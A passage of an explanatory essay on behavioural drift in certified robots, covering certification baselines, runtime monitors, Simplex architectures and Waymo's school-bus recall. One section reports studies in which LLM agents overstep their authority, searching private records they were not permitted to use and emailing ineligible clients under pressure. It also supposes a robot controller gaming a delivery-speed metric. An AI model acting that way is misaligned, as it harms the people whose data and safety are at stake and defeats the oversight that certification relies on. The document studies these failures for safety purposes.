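# Behavioural drift in certified robots, and whether fixed runtime boundaries can prevent it

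## What is approved when a robot is certified

Robot certification is a judgement by a body independent of the maker that a robot complies with the rules for its design and use. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that this judgement is legal rather than scientific: a certificate does not guarantee that the robot is safe, only that the law counts it as safe enough and the risk of using it as acceptable. Much of the evidence comes from tests. After certification, the robot may learn from its work, wear or receive new software, or its surroundings may change, and over months its behaviour can move away from what the certifier judged. This gradual and lasting change is called behavioural drift. One proposed remedy is to fix limits at approval and have something other than the learned software enforce them for as long as the robot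 runs.

### An invented hospital robot

Delivery robots already work in hospitals. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, cites a company's count of more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries by one model, Moxi. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), a paper from the ROPOD project on moving beds and trolleys with wheeled robots, lists the constant movement of people and the need to use lifts among the difficulties of the work.

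An invented example of such a robot is a wheeled cabinet that carries meal trays and linen on two wards. It may not carry medicines, drive faster than 1.0 metre per second (a slow walk), or come closer than 0.5 metres to a person.

The robot's steering comes from a learned controller, software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing out the rules. It takes in camera and laser readings and proposes a speed and direction. Nobody can fully verify such software, partly because there is no complete description of correct behaviour to check it against. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers often choose machine learning precisely because a model can learn from examples what they cannot fully specify.

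*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an arrangement in which a learned model may propose a movement, while simpler local controllers enforce validated limits on workspace, speed and force. The runtime monitor is the component that compares the robot's state or proposed action with those limits. It can be much easier to verify than the whole robot because it does so much less.

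If the controller proposes 1.3 metres per second in an empty corridor, the monitor compares that with the limit of 1.0 and rejects it. The distance limit is harder to enforce, because if the monitor acts only when a patient is 0.5 metres away, the robot can't stop in time. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.0 metre per second every second. At the speed limit, it travels 0.2 metres before it starts braking and another 0.5 metres before it stops. The monitor therefore has to act at 1.2 metres for the robot to stop 0.5 metres from someone standing still.

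When an action is rejected, the robot switches to a fallback, which is a simple, verified behaviour. For the hospital robot this is usually a controlled stop. But stopping is not safe for every machine, such as a robot that is balancing or supporting a person (Yang and colleagues). Even a linen trolley is a nuisance if it stops in a lift doorway. Eide and Holt therefore ask for a fixed sequence in which the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person, and waits.

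### The envelope and the baseline

The certified envelope is the set of tasks, places, conditions and physical limits within which the robot is approved to act. For the invented robot, these are the two wards, the trays and linen, and the limits on speed and distance.

The part of the envelope that describes the surroundings is the operational design domain. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely. Here it would cover the corridors of the two wards, their floors and lighting, and how crowded they get. Leaving the domain is not in itself an accident. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* explains that performance may fall outside it without any safety problem following. The concept is also loosely defined. Some engineers use it for the conditions they expect, and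 others for the conditions they can write down, which may be considerably fewer. Yang and colleagues reject labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad, because they omit things that directly change the risk, such as the load, the tools and how near people come.

The certified baseline, by contrast, is the recorded range of behaviour and surroundings on which the approval rested, and drift is measured against it. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), the sequel to their proposal, treats the baseline as a region rather than a point and includes the range of surroundings used in the tests. Some invented figures for the hospital robot show how far the baseline can differ from the envelope.

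| | Certified envelope (what the robot may do) | Certified baseline (what testers recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 1.0 m/s | mostly 0.6 to 0.8 m/s |
| Distance from people | at least 0.5 m | mostly 0.9 to 1.4 m |
| Load | trays and linen, no medicines | trays and linen, up to 15 kg |
| Surroundings | two named wards | the same wards by day, with up to 12 people in the corridor |

A robot that starts passing every patient at 0.55 metres is still within the limits of its envelope, but it has departed from its baseline. The tests offer little evidence about how patients on crutches cope with this behaviour.

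### Approval at a single moment

Certifiers developed their methods for machines that do not change. In *Runtime Certification?*, Rushby (2008) describes the traditional requirement that the software, the system around it and the supporting documents all be open to scrutiny in their final form. This makes sense for a fixed program, because the certifier's evidence still describes the program running ten years later. Rushby judged that these methods had become effective enough for accidents to be rare within the conditions that designers had anticipated.

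The weak point is the conditions. Rushby suggests writing the case for approval as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Certification approves the claim that system S meets requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. For the hospital robot, S is its software and R is the requirement to stay at least 0.5 metres from patients. One assumption is that the brakes work as they did in the tests. If learning or an update changes S, the proof no longer covers the program that is running. Wear and new surroundings leave S unchanged but make an assumption false. If the brakes wear to half their strength, for example, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop instead of 0.7. A monitor that still starts braking 1.2 metres from a patient will then bring the robot to rest against the patient.

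Certified aircraft have suffered failures of this type. Rushby describes one on a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. The unit that supplied the autopilot with motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure was designed for at most one faulty accelerometer. The autopilot then responded to effectively random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

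Machines that learn put more of the assumptions in doubt at once. Fisher and colleagues observe that current certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the machine's life. Yang and colleagues list the events that can undo an approval without any visible failure: retraining, new firmware, a replaced or recalibrated sensor, a different payload, a network change, new users or tasks. The literature largely agrees on this point. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds certification based on a pre-deployment snapshot "poorly matched" to systems whose models and surroundings keep changing.

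Not every change should void the certificate. Rushby notes that an assumption can fail at a moment when nothing depends on it, and Fisher and colleagues allow that some changes don't affect safety, so the robot could carry on. Recalling the hospital robot whenever a ward moves its furniture would make it useless. But a dated certificate contains no method for telling the harmless changes from the others. Some laws add duties after approval, such as the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems on the market, but the person on the ward still has to know whether the robot matches the one that was certified.

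### Capability and permission

A test shows what a robot can do, but not whether it is permitted to do it in a particular building. The hospital robot can carry lunch trays, so it could also carry a box of tablets, which weighs less, but it is not permitted to deliver medicines.

In September 2026, Eide and Holt built ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) on the distinction between capability and permission. They treat capability as a property of the system, and permission as a relation between the system, the place, the people in it and the supervision available. In one of their examples, a care-home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should recognise that medication lies outside its authority, decline politely, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. Their companion paper on healthcare, *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), adds that the same machine in the same building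 might deliver a meal or help a patient from bed to wheelchair. A failed delivery is an inconvenience but a failed transfer can injure someone, so approval for meals should not count towards approval for transfers.

ARC divides approval into three layers.

Model validation uses a benchmark to test whether the AI model alone responds safely to physical constraints. Eide and Holt propose ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind test. They cite a related Google DeepMind benchmark in which every major model broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to reason about a particular robot's body, physics and images together. The models they name, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 and have successors, so the figure is better evidence that such a layer is needed than of how today's models behave.

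System certification covers the whole robot. An independent body scores it on eight dimensions, including awareness of its surroundings, self-correction and respect for its limits. The scores are kept separate so that a weakness in one dimension still counts when the average is high. In ARC's worked example, a hypothetical meal-delivery robot in a care home has a weighted average of 857 out of 1,000. It receives only a conditional pass because its score for coping with unfamiliar situations is 720, below an illustrative minimum of 750.

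A robot receives permission to operate through operational authorization, in which the site operator and a named responsible person issue a grant for one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A second robot of the same model on the same ward would need its own grant. The grant starts as provisional, becomes "earned" after supervised work, and drops a level automatically if the robot's record no longer meets the conditions for its current level. ARC also caps autonomy according to how much the robot may learn on the job.

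The thresholds deserve some suspicion. In the care-home example, the robot earns its grant after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Even 400 hours without an intervention would be weak evidence that the robot meets that limit. By the usual rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, the true rate could still be about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. In *CRAB-H*, Eide and Holt apply the same rule to 20 patient transfers without a failure, where the true failure rate could still be about 14 per cent. They also describe the ARC thresholds as proposals that nobody has yet validated.

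ARC is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and no regulator has adopted it. Its authors work at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems and drafted two of the three layers. But its central distinction does not depend on the company. Yang and colleagues also tie every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task, body, environment and authority structure, and they separate proposing an action from having the authority to carry it out.

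ARC says that a robot that learns on site may be substantively different after 90 days. This qualifies its earlier statement that "Capability is invariant; authorization is context-dependent," which is true of one robot moved between two buildings but not of one robot over time. If the robot has changed, its permission is attached to a capability that no longer exists in the form that someone assessed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for software agents and takes the strict view that where a change through learning bears on what the agent may do, its earlier authority does not continue merely because it is the same agent.

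### Robots that check their own bounds

The idea that a robot could detect when its approval no longer applies predates ARC. Rushby proposed in 2008 that monitors should check the assumptions behind a certificate while the system runs. Ten years later, Fisher and colleagues designed an architecture for robots that do this and called it self-certification. The robot assesses whether it "remains within the bounds under which it was certified" and takes some remedial action if it is leaving them, but it does not certify itself again.

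For this it needs an up-to-date description of its own parts (the self model) and a description of the certified limits (the safety model), which engineers extract from the documents behind the certificate. Their example is a drone that must report its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The health monitoring detects a damaged antenna and updates the self model. A runtime monitor then determines that the drone cannot meet the reporting requirement without the antenna, and alerts the decision-making software, which searches for a solution. The antenna may still be able to send and have only stopped receiving, or another channel may work. In the worst case, the drone makes an emergency landing.

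A dead antenna is easy to detect. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is often harder to catch, and gradual drift is much more like this second fault. They also expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety documents are long and informal. The work is still unfinished. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for design, operation and later updates, but covers only the design phase in detail, using an illustrative nuclear inspection robot.

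Detecting a departure also does not prevent it. A governance boundary is an explicit limit on what a system may do or become, enforced by something other than its learned part. The hospital robot's speed limit of 1.0 metre per second is such a boundary if the monitor can overrule the controller every time. Otherwise, the limit is documented but not enforced. Eide and Holt distinguish between whether a working robot was certified and whether it still complies with what was certified. If a boundary held whatever the controller learned, certification would be enough to show that the robot still complied, at least for the behaviour the boundary limits. Can a boundary fixed at approval keep a robot's later behaviour within what was approved?

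## What behavioural drift is, and where it has been observed

Whether a fixed boundary can prevent drift depends on what counts as drift. Behavioural drift is a gradual, lasting departure of a deployed system's behaviour from the behaviour that the certifier approved. New software that leaves a hospital robot's behaviour unchanged does not count, and neither does a change that lasts only an afternoon. The certified behaviour must also be on record, because without that baseline the only evidence of drift would be the nurses' impression that the robot used to keep further away.

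A sudden fault, such as the dead antenna on Fisher and colleagues' drone, happens faster than drift and is usually easier to see. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt make the same distinction for changes in the robot's surroundings. A door that opens into an uncleared area calls for an immediate physical response, while a slow change in the people and objects in the corridor calls for a review of the approval.

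A single violation isn't drift either. If the robot once passes a visitor at 0.45 metres when its minimum distance is 0.5, somebody should look into it, but one close pass is weak evidence that the robot's behaviour has changed. Eide and Holt would hold a single bad reading in "quarantine" until a second reading, or a check on where the first came from, confirms it. A robot can also drift for months without violating any limit.

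Approved adaptation is change that the certifier agreed to in advance. If the certificate allows a hospital robot to learn the quietest route through each ward, the robot stays within its certified behaviour when it does so, even though its path changes between January and June.

Software updates are a source of drift, although the word "gradual" in the definition has to be read loosely to include them. A single update can change a robot's behaviour overnight, so on a strict reading it is a step and not drift. But a robot that receives an update every few weeks moves away from its baseline in a series of steps. As with worn parts, nothing visibly breaks, but the testers' records still go out of date.

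### Distance from the baseline

Eide and Holt turn the idea of departure into a formula:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all points b in B

Here S(t) is the robot's observed state at time t (not its software, as in Rushby's theorem), and B is the baseline region. The formula gives the distance from that state to the nearest point in B, so the distance is zero when the state is inside B. The robot complies if the distance is zero or stays within a tolerance that the approval specifies.

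For example, the invented hospital robot's baseline covers speeds of 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second and passing distances of 0.9 to 1.4 metres. If the robot travels at 0.7 metres per second and passes people at 0.55 metres, the nearest baseline point has the same speed and a passing distance of 0.9 metres, so Δ is 0.35.

If the robot also speeds up to 0.95 metres per second, it is 0.15 metres per second too fast and 0.35 metres too close. The usual way of combining the two gives √(0.15² + 0.35²), or about 0.38, but this adds metres per second to metres. If an engineer records the passing distance in centimetres, the answer becomes 35 and the speeding barely affects the result. If she instead divides each excess by the width of its baseline range, the speeding comes to 0.75 and the closeness to 0.70, so the speeding looks like the bigger problem. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not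 settled how to put unlike quantities on one scale. They also leave open how to handle missing data and combine readings over time.

That last omission matters for drift because Δ(t) describes only one moment. A robot that swerves round a dropped tray may have a positive Δ for two seconds, and a robot that has passed everybody too closely for months may have the same value. Telling them apart requires tracking Δ over weeks, which is a statistical problem.

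Δ also misses changes that stay inside B. Suppose the robot's passing distances were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.4 metres in the tests, and it now passes everybody at exactly 0.9. Every reading is still inside B, so Δ stays at zero even though the average gap has shrunk by 0.25 metres. Detecting this change requires comparing the full distributions of readings. *ARC-2* suggests standard measures, including the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it would be 0.25 metres.

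Eide and Holt admit that, in practice, nobody can observe Δ(t) directly as a single number. The operator has to infer the distance from proxies, such as logged speeds or the results of a fixed test. Eide and Holt want each permission to operate to specify its proxies, how often the operator measures them, and which readings trigger a full evaluation. They sort the proxies by four kinds of drift, using invented examples from a hospital robot.

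| Kind of drift | What has moved | Possible sign in the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | safety-relevant outputs of the AI model | different answers to a fixed set of test images |
| Cognitive | the abilities that the certification benchmark scored | more failed recoveries when something blocks the corridor |
| Operational | performance of the task within its limits | closer passes, longer stopping distances |
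| Environmental | the surroundings | 20 people in the corridor, where the tests had at most 12 |

Model, cognitive and operational drift correspond to ARC's three layers of approval, and environmental drift is an additional category. The four categories describe how a problem shows up, not what caused it. Worn brakes, for example, would show up as operational drift even though the model hadn't changed, while one bad update could show up as model, cognitive and operational drift at once. Eide and Holt warn that an operator who monitors only one or two kinds of drift will miss failures that spread across several.

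*ARC-2* presents no evidence yet that the scheme works. It reports no trial on a real or simulated robot, and so no rate of false alarms or missed cases, and it describes this as its most important gap. The scheme is still useful as a definition because it requires the certifier to record what the robot's later behaviour will be compared with.

### Four hard cases

**The ward is rebuilt.** During summer building work, the hospital narrows a corridor from 2.4 to 1.8 metres. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and keeps 0.1 metres from its own wall. A person standing against the opposite wall takes up 0.5 metres, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.2 metres to 0.6. The software is unchanged and the robot drives exactly as it did in the tests, but its passing distance is now outside the baseline.

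Eide and Holt class this as environmental drift. They argue that the baseline is no longer a valid reference, so the operator should recertify the robot in the new surroundings or revise its operational design domain rather than cut its authority. The diagnosis is convincing, but until somebody finishes the recertification, this response leaves the robot working with full authority in a corridor for which there is no evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was more cautious in 2026 about a fault that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its cars while it was still developing a permanent remedy.

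If the robot starts delivering lunches in six minutes instead of eight, that is also drift, because the formula counts improvements and declines equally. Eide and Holt think this is right, because a better score is ambiguous. The robot may have learned something, its tasks may have become easier, or it may be doing better on the quantity that people measure at the expense of one that they don't. In a hospital corridor, the obvious candidate for that unmeasured quantity is the space it leaves around patients. Somebody has to find out how the robot saved the two minutes before treating the change as good news.

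**The supplier replaces the model behind the same name.** Suppose the robot's planning model runs on the supplier's servers under the name Planner 2, and the supplier swaps in a new version. The certificate still refers to Planner 2. The operator has no file to check and can only send the model a fixed set of inputs and compare the answers with the old ones. If the model ran on the robot, the operator could compute a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. Eide and Holt consider a hash necessary but not sufficient, and for a model that keeps learning it changes all the time anyway.

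If the answers match, there is no sign of drift on those inputs. But the certifier's evidence is about a different program, so the replacement is an unapproved change from the first night, even if it causes drift only when the behaviour changes.

**The behaviour shifts but breaks no limit.** This is the case of the robot that passes everyone at 0.55 metres. Its Δ is 0.35, so whether anyone investigates depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 would lead to an investigation, but with a tolerance of 0.4 the robot counts as compliant. The tolerance is in effect a second, tighter set of limits, and *ARC-2* leaves its value to each deployment. Of the four cases, this is the most awkward for the proposal to control drift with a fixed boundary, because the drift continues even when the boundary works perfectly.

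### The case for letting a robot change

A hospital that buys a learning robot is paying for a machine whose behaviour will change within a year. On this view, drift is what the hospital wants from the robot, and a definition is wrong to treat every departure from the baseline as a compliance question.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving themselves after deployment, argues that the problem lies with robots that don't, because they were trained on a snapshot of the world and become less suited to their work as their tasks, their building and their own bodies change. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that humanoid robots must keep fine-tuning their models to acquire human-like skills, and expects people and robots to adapt to each other.

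Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's experience, persists, and involves a mechanism by which the robot itself explores, reflects or reconfigures. A persistent change that comes from the robot's own experience is very close to drift. A robot that changes in this way will eventually leave its baseline, unless the certifier defined the baseline very broadly.

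The objection is strongest where a robot compensates for its own ageing. If the hospital robot's left wheel wears down, the robot pulls to the left, and with a frozen controller it runs closer and closer to the wall. A learning controller can preserve the approved behaviour by correcting the steering to hold the original line. Anyone measuring drift should therefore measure what the robot does in the corridor, because a comparison of software versions or motor commands would flag the learning controller and miss the drift under the frozen one.

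The objection is weaker on the question of what to compare the robot with. Nguyen and colleagues write the value of each period in a robot's life roughly as follows:

useful work − ρ₁ · D(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) − ρ₂ · R(sₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The state sₙ covers the robot's control policy, perception, memory, planning and body. D penalises changes faster than anyone can verify, R penalises the loss of old abilities, and the two ρ terms weight these penalties. Every state must also lie in a safe region. But D and R compare the robot only with its previous state. If its passing distance shrinks by a trivial one centimetre a week, its closest passes go from 0.9 to 0.55 metres in 35 weeks. A comparison with the original baseline shows the full 35-centimetre reduction, which week-to-week comparisons do not.

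So even people who want robots to change have a use for a fixed reference, and Nguyen and colleagues also keep a fixed limit, the safe region. They reject the assumption that the baseline describes how the robot should always behave, but the definition of drift doesn't require that assumption. If a robot has drifted for the better, it needs new evidence and a new baseline.

### Learning and wear in robots

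The evidence that drift occurs is uneven, and for learning robots it is mostly indirect. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid systems remain frozen after deployment, which limits how much drift from learning anyone could have recorded. They found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids and no standard way to evaluate a robot under continuous drift. They propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what drawbacks the change has while it is under way, and how often safety gets worse as a result.

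They also report that existing systems do not explicitly stop an update from erasing a safety-critical ability. A hospital robot that learned to handle a new type of trolley could therefore become worse at stopping for a walking frame. This shows that there is an opportunity for harmful drift, but not how often it has occurred.

The survey lists hardware degradation, sensor drift and maintenance among the things that keep changing after deployment, and it finds that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body. The list doesn't include rates of change. It is easy to work out how a worn brake or a miscalibrated sensor would shift a robot's behaviour, but a hospital deciding when to retest would also need to know by how much. The change in stopping distance or calibration over a year of deliveries depends on the robot, its loads and its maintenance.

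### Long tasks by software agents

Researchers have counted unauthorised actions more thoroughly in software agents than in robots. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search and email. They have no moving parts to wear out and cannot collide with patients, and the two studies below lasted for sessions rather than months. The studies are relevant to robots mainly because similar language models increasingly plan what robots do.

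*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, the agent must draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker is involved, and nobody tells the agent to look further.

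The team ran 13 models through these tasks, for a total of 25,207 runs, including comparisons of different agent designs. They counted a run as drift if the agent made any tool call on a list of violations. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks drifted in 43 to 61 per cent of their runs. Llama models drifted in fewer than 18 per cent, but they completed far less of the work and so had fewer chances to commit a violation. The shortcuts were seldom necessary, since at least one run finished the job without a violation on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed.

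Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs by two probe models had strayed. One probe, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest drift rate on the full test, at 61 per cent, which may be partly because selection favoured tasks on which it had already failed. The other probe, Llama-3.3-70B, drifted in only 17 per cent of runs, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

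A bigger difficulty is that behavioural drift is a change over time, whereas these results show a stable tendency to overstep, present from the first day. One violation in one session is enough to count, and when the team repeated the runs four times, each model's rate hardly moved, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. The finding still matters for baselines. If certifiers check only whether an agent finishes its task, they could approve one that exceeds its authority in half its runs. The overstepping would then be part of the recorded baseline, and later measurements would show no drift.

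When agents gathered data they didn't need, they mostly did so between 20 and 50 per cent of the way through a single run. They most often went beyond the requested task, or carried on after the intended end, at 60 to 80 per cent, and used forbidden tools later still. A test that stopped halfway would therefore miss much of the worst behaviour.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) comes closer to gradual change, because the pressure on the agent builds up. Voroshilov simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records. The agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 people qualified. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the number was too low, but never told the agent to contact anyone ineligible.

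Voroshilov compared two sets of instructions. One stated the three conditions for receiving an email, and the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions stated and in 13 of 15 without them. If the instructions made no difference, a gap that large would arise about once in 400 times (Fisher's exact test). The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first group, but that figure comes from a milder version with three complaints. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people.

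Before sending anything, the agent searched for people outside the permitted audience at least once in all 30 runs. With the conditions stated, it usually found them but did not email them, so an observer who counted only the emails would have recorded a problem in 4 runs, while one who read the search history would have recorded it in 15. Similarly, a hospital robot's learned controller could increasingly propose to pass too close, but the robot's movements would look unchanged because the monitor kept overriding it.

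Voroshilov calls this an existence proof, and it comes from one invented firm and mainly one model, DeepSeek's chat model. He judged the violations himself, and he has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The experiment also does not quite compare an approved agent with a drifted one, because the agent in the vague condition was never told its limits and so had no stated permission to drift from. The finding is better read as a reason to write the envelope down where the machine can use it.

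### A software release and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis provide evidence from the field, supported by a regulator's documents. In autumn 2025, the taxis repeatedly failed to stop, and remain stopped, for school buses showing their stop signals in Austin and Atlanta. Texas law requires drivers to do both.

Waymo reported and explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car yielding to a stopped school bus as an obstruction. The car then drove on to get out of the bus's way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

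According to Waymo, the feature existed before the release, but the behaviour did not appear until the release. If so, the release caused the behaviour through an interaction between a new prediction method and an old rule about courtesy to buses. A reviewer who examined only the changed code would have had trouble seeing that interaction.

Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

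This account is the manufacturer's own, and the release may not explain every incident. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations in a period that began in May 2025, three months before the release. The recall also covers only cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon, whereas NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers any passing of a school bus that is loading, unloading or about to do so, or that has its stop arm out. In that letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in the car at each incident and for every relevant design change since March 2020. Those records could show which behaviour the August release introduced and which was there before.

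People outside Waymo found much of the evidence. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident in Atlanta. An assistant police chief for the Austin school district said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported the cars. Staff discovered the violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses.

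The car's behaviour lasted for weeks and no part of the car had failed, but it arrived in one release, so it meets the definition of drift only with the reservation about updates. There was also no certified baseline in Eide and Holt's sense. The comparison in the recall report is with earlier releases and with correct conduct around a school bus.

According to the report, the sensors and collision-avoidance systems remained fully functional as the cars drove past the buses. This detail matters most for the argument about boundaries, because a boundary against collisions would not have stopped the cars. An overall safety score would not have revealed much either. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says the company has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even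 of a fleet that had started passing school buses.

The fix made staying put for a school bus with active signals a higher priority than getting out of its way, but the incidents continued. In a November letter to Waymo, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may have been running the old software. The old software can't explain an incident on 1 December, which district police cited in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* as evidence that the changes had not resolved the problem.

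The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but a person gave the wrong answer, and no correction to the car's predictions would have prevented that.

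By late January, Austin's count had reached 23 violations. Four of them were added over roughly ten weeks that included the Christmas holidays. That rate is well below the 1.5 a week that the district had reported in November, so the fix probably helped there.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known incidents had occurred after the company declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The weekly rate of incidents may still have fallen after the fix, because it was completed only eight weeks after the first incident that Waymo attributes to the release. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents came from the August defect, remote assistance,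 or something else.

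## Why a fixed boundary can hold a changing controller

The school-bus incidents showed that a limit affects only the behaviour engineers wrote it for. There is a good argument that a limit can keep constraining that behaviour however the learned controller changes, because the proof assumes nothing about the controller. The proof does assume a good deal about the rest of the robot, though, and those assumptions can also become false over time.

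### Propose, check, take over

The hospital robot's arrangement of learned controller, monitor and fallback is called the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper. The monitor checks a proposed command by predicting the state it would lead to.

The monitor has to predict because machines have momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that break no limit now from the smaller group in which the machine can still avoid breaking one later. The monitor has to keep the machine within this smaller group, called the safe set.

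For the hospital robot, the difference between the two comes from its stopping distance:

vt + v²/(2a)

In this formula, v is the speed, t the reaction time (including the wait for the monitor's next check) and a the deceleration under braking. At 1.0 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.0 m/s², the formula gives the same 0.7 metres as before, so braking has to start at least 1.2 metres from a patient. If the engineers add a 10-centimetre margin and set the monitor to act at 1.3 metres, the robot stops 0.6 metres from the patient.

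Suppose the controller learns over several months that faster deliveries score better, and begins to propose 1.5 metres per second. At that speed the robot would need more than 1.4 metres to stop, so braking 1.3 metres from the patient would end in a collision. But the monitor also enforces the speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, so the robot still stops 0.6 metres from the patient.

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system, Auto GCAS, predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Auto GCAS needed no information about the pilot's condition to do this.

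In the original Simplex design, somebody must prove in advance that the fallback is safe, which is difficult for machines with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, machines in which computers control physical processes.) Its monitor always stores a complete plan that ends safely, such as braking to a halt and staying there. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command, and a second unverified controller builds a plan that starts with it. The monitor simulates this plan. If the plan is safe to the end, it replaces the stored one and the machine carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

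The hospital robot's plan might be to drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake. As the robot approaches a patient, its newest plan would eventually have it stop too close. The monitor rejects that plan, and the robot carries out what is left of the previous one, which is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller produces, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. The proof doesn't guarantee that the machine does any work, since a monitor that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions. They show separately that the learned controller keeps full control when its commands always leave a safe way out, the second controller always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

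### Changing a command as little as possible

Stopping a robot because it proposes 1.1 metres per second in an empty corridor is excessive. A safety filter instead sends the motors the permitted command closest to the proposed one, which here is 1.0 metre per second.

To decide which commands are permitted, engineers need a measure of how much room the robot has left. This is a function h(x) of the robot's state x. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a robot heading towards somebody who is standing still at distance d, and ignoring reaction time for simplicity, it could be:

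h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left over, beyond the required 0.5 metres, if the robot braked fully now.

The filter's purpose is to make the safe set forward invariant, which means that a system that starts in the set stays there. With C for the safe set and t₀ for the starting time:

x(t₀) ∈ C ⟹ x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀

The control barrier condition achieves this by limiting how fast the margin h may shrink:

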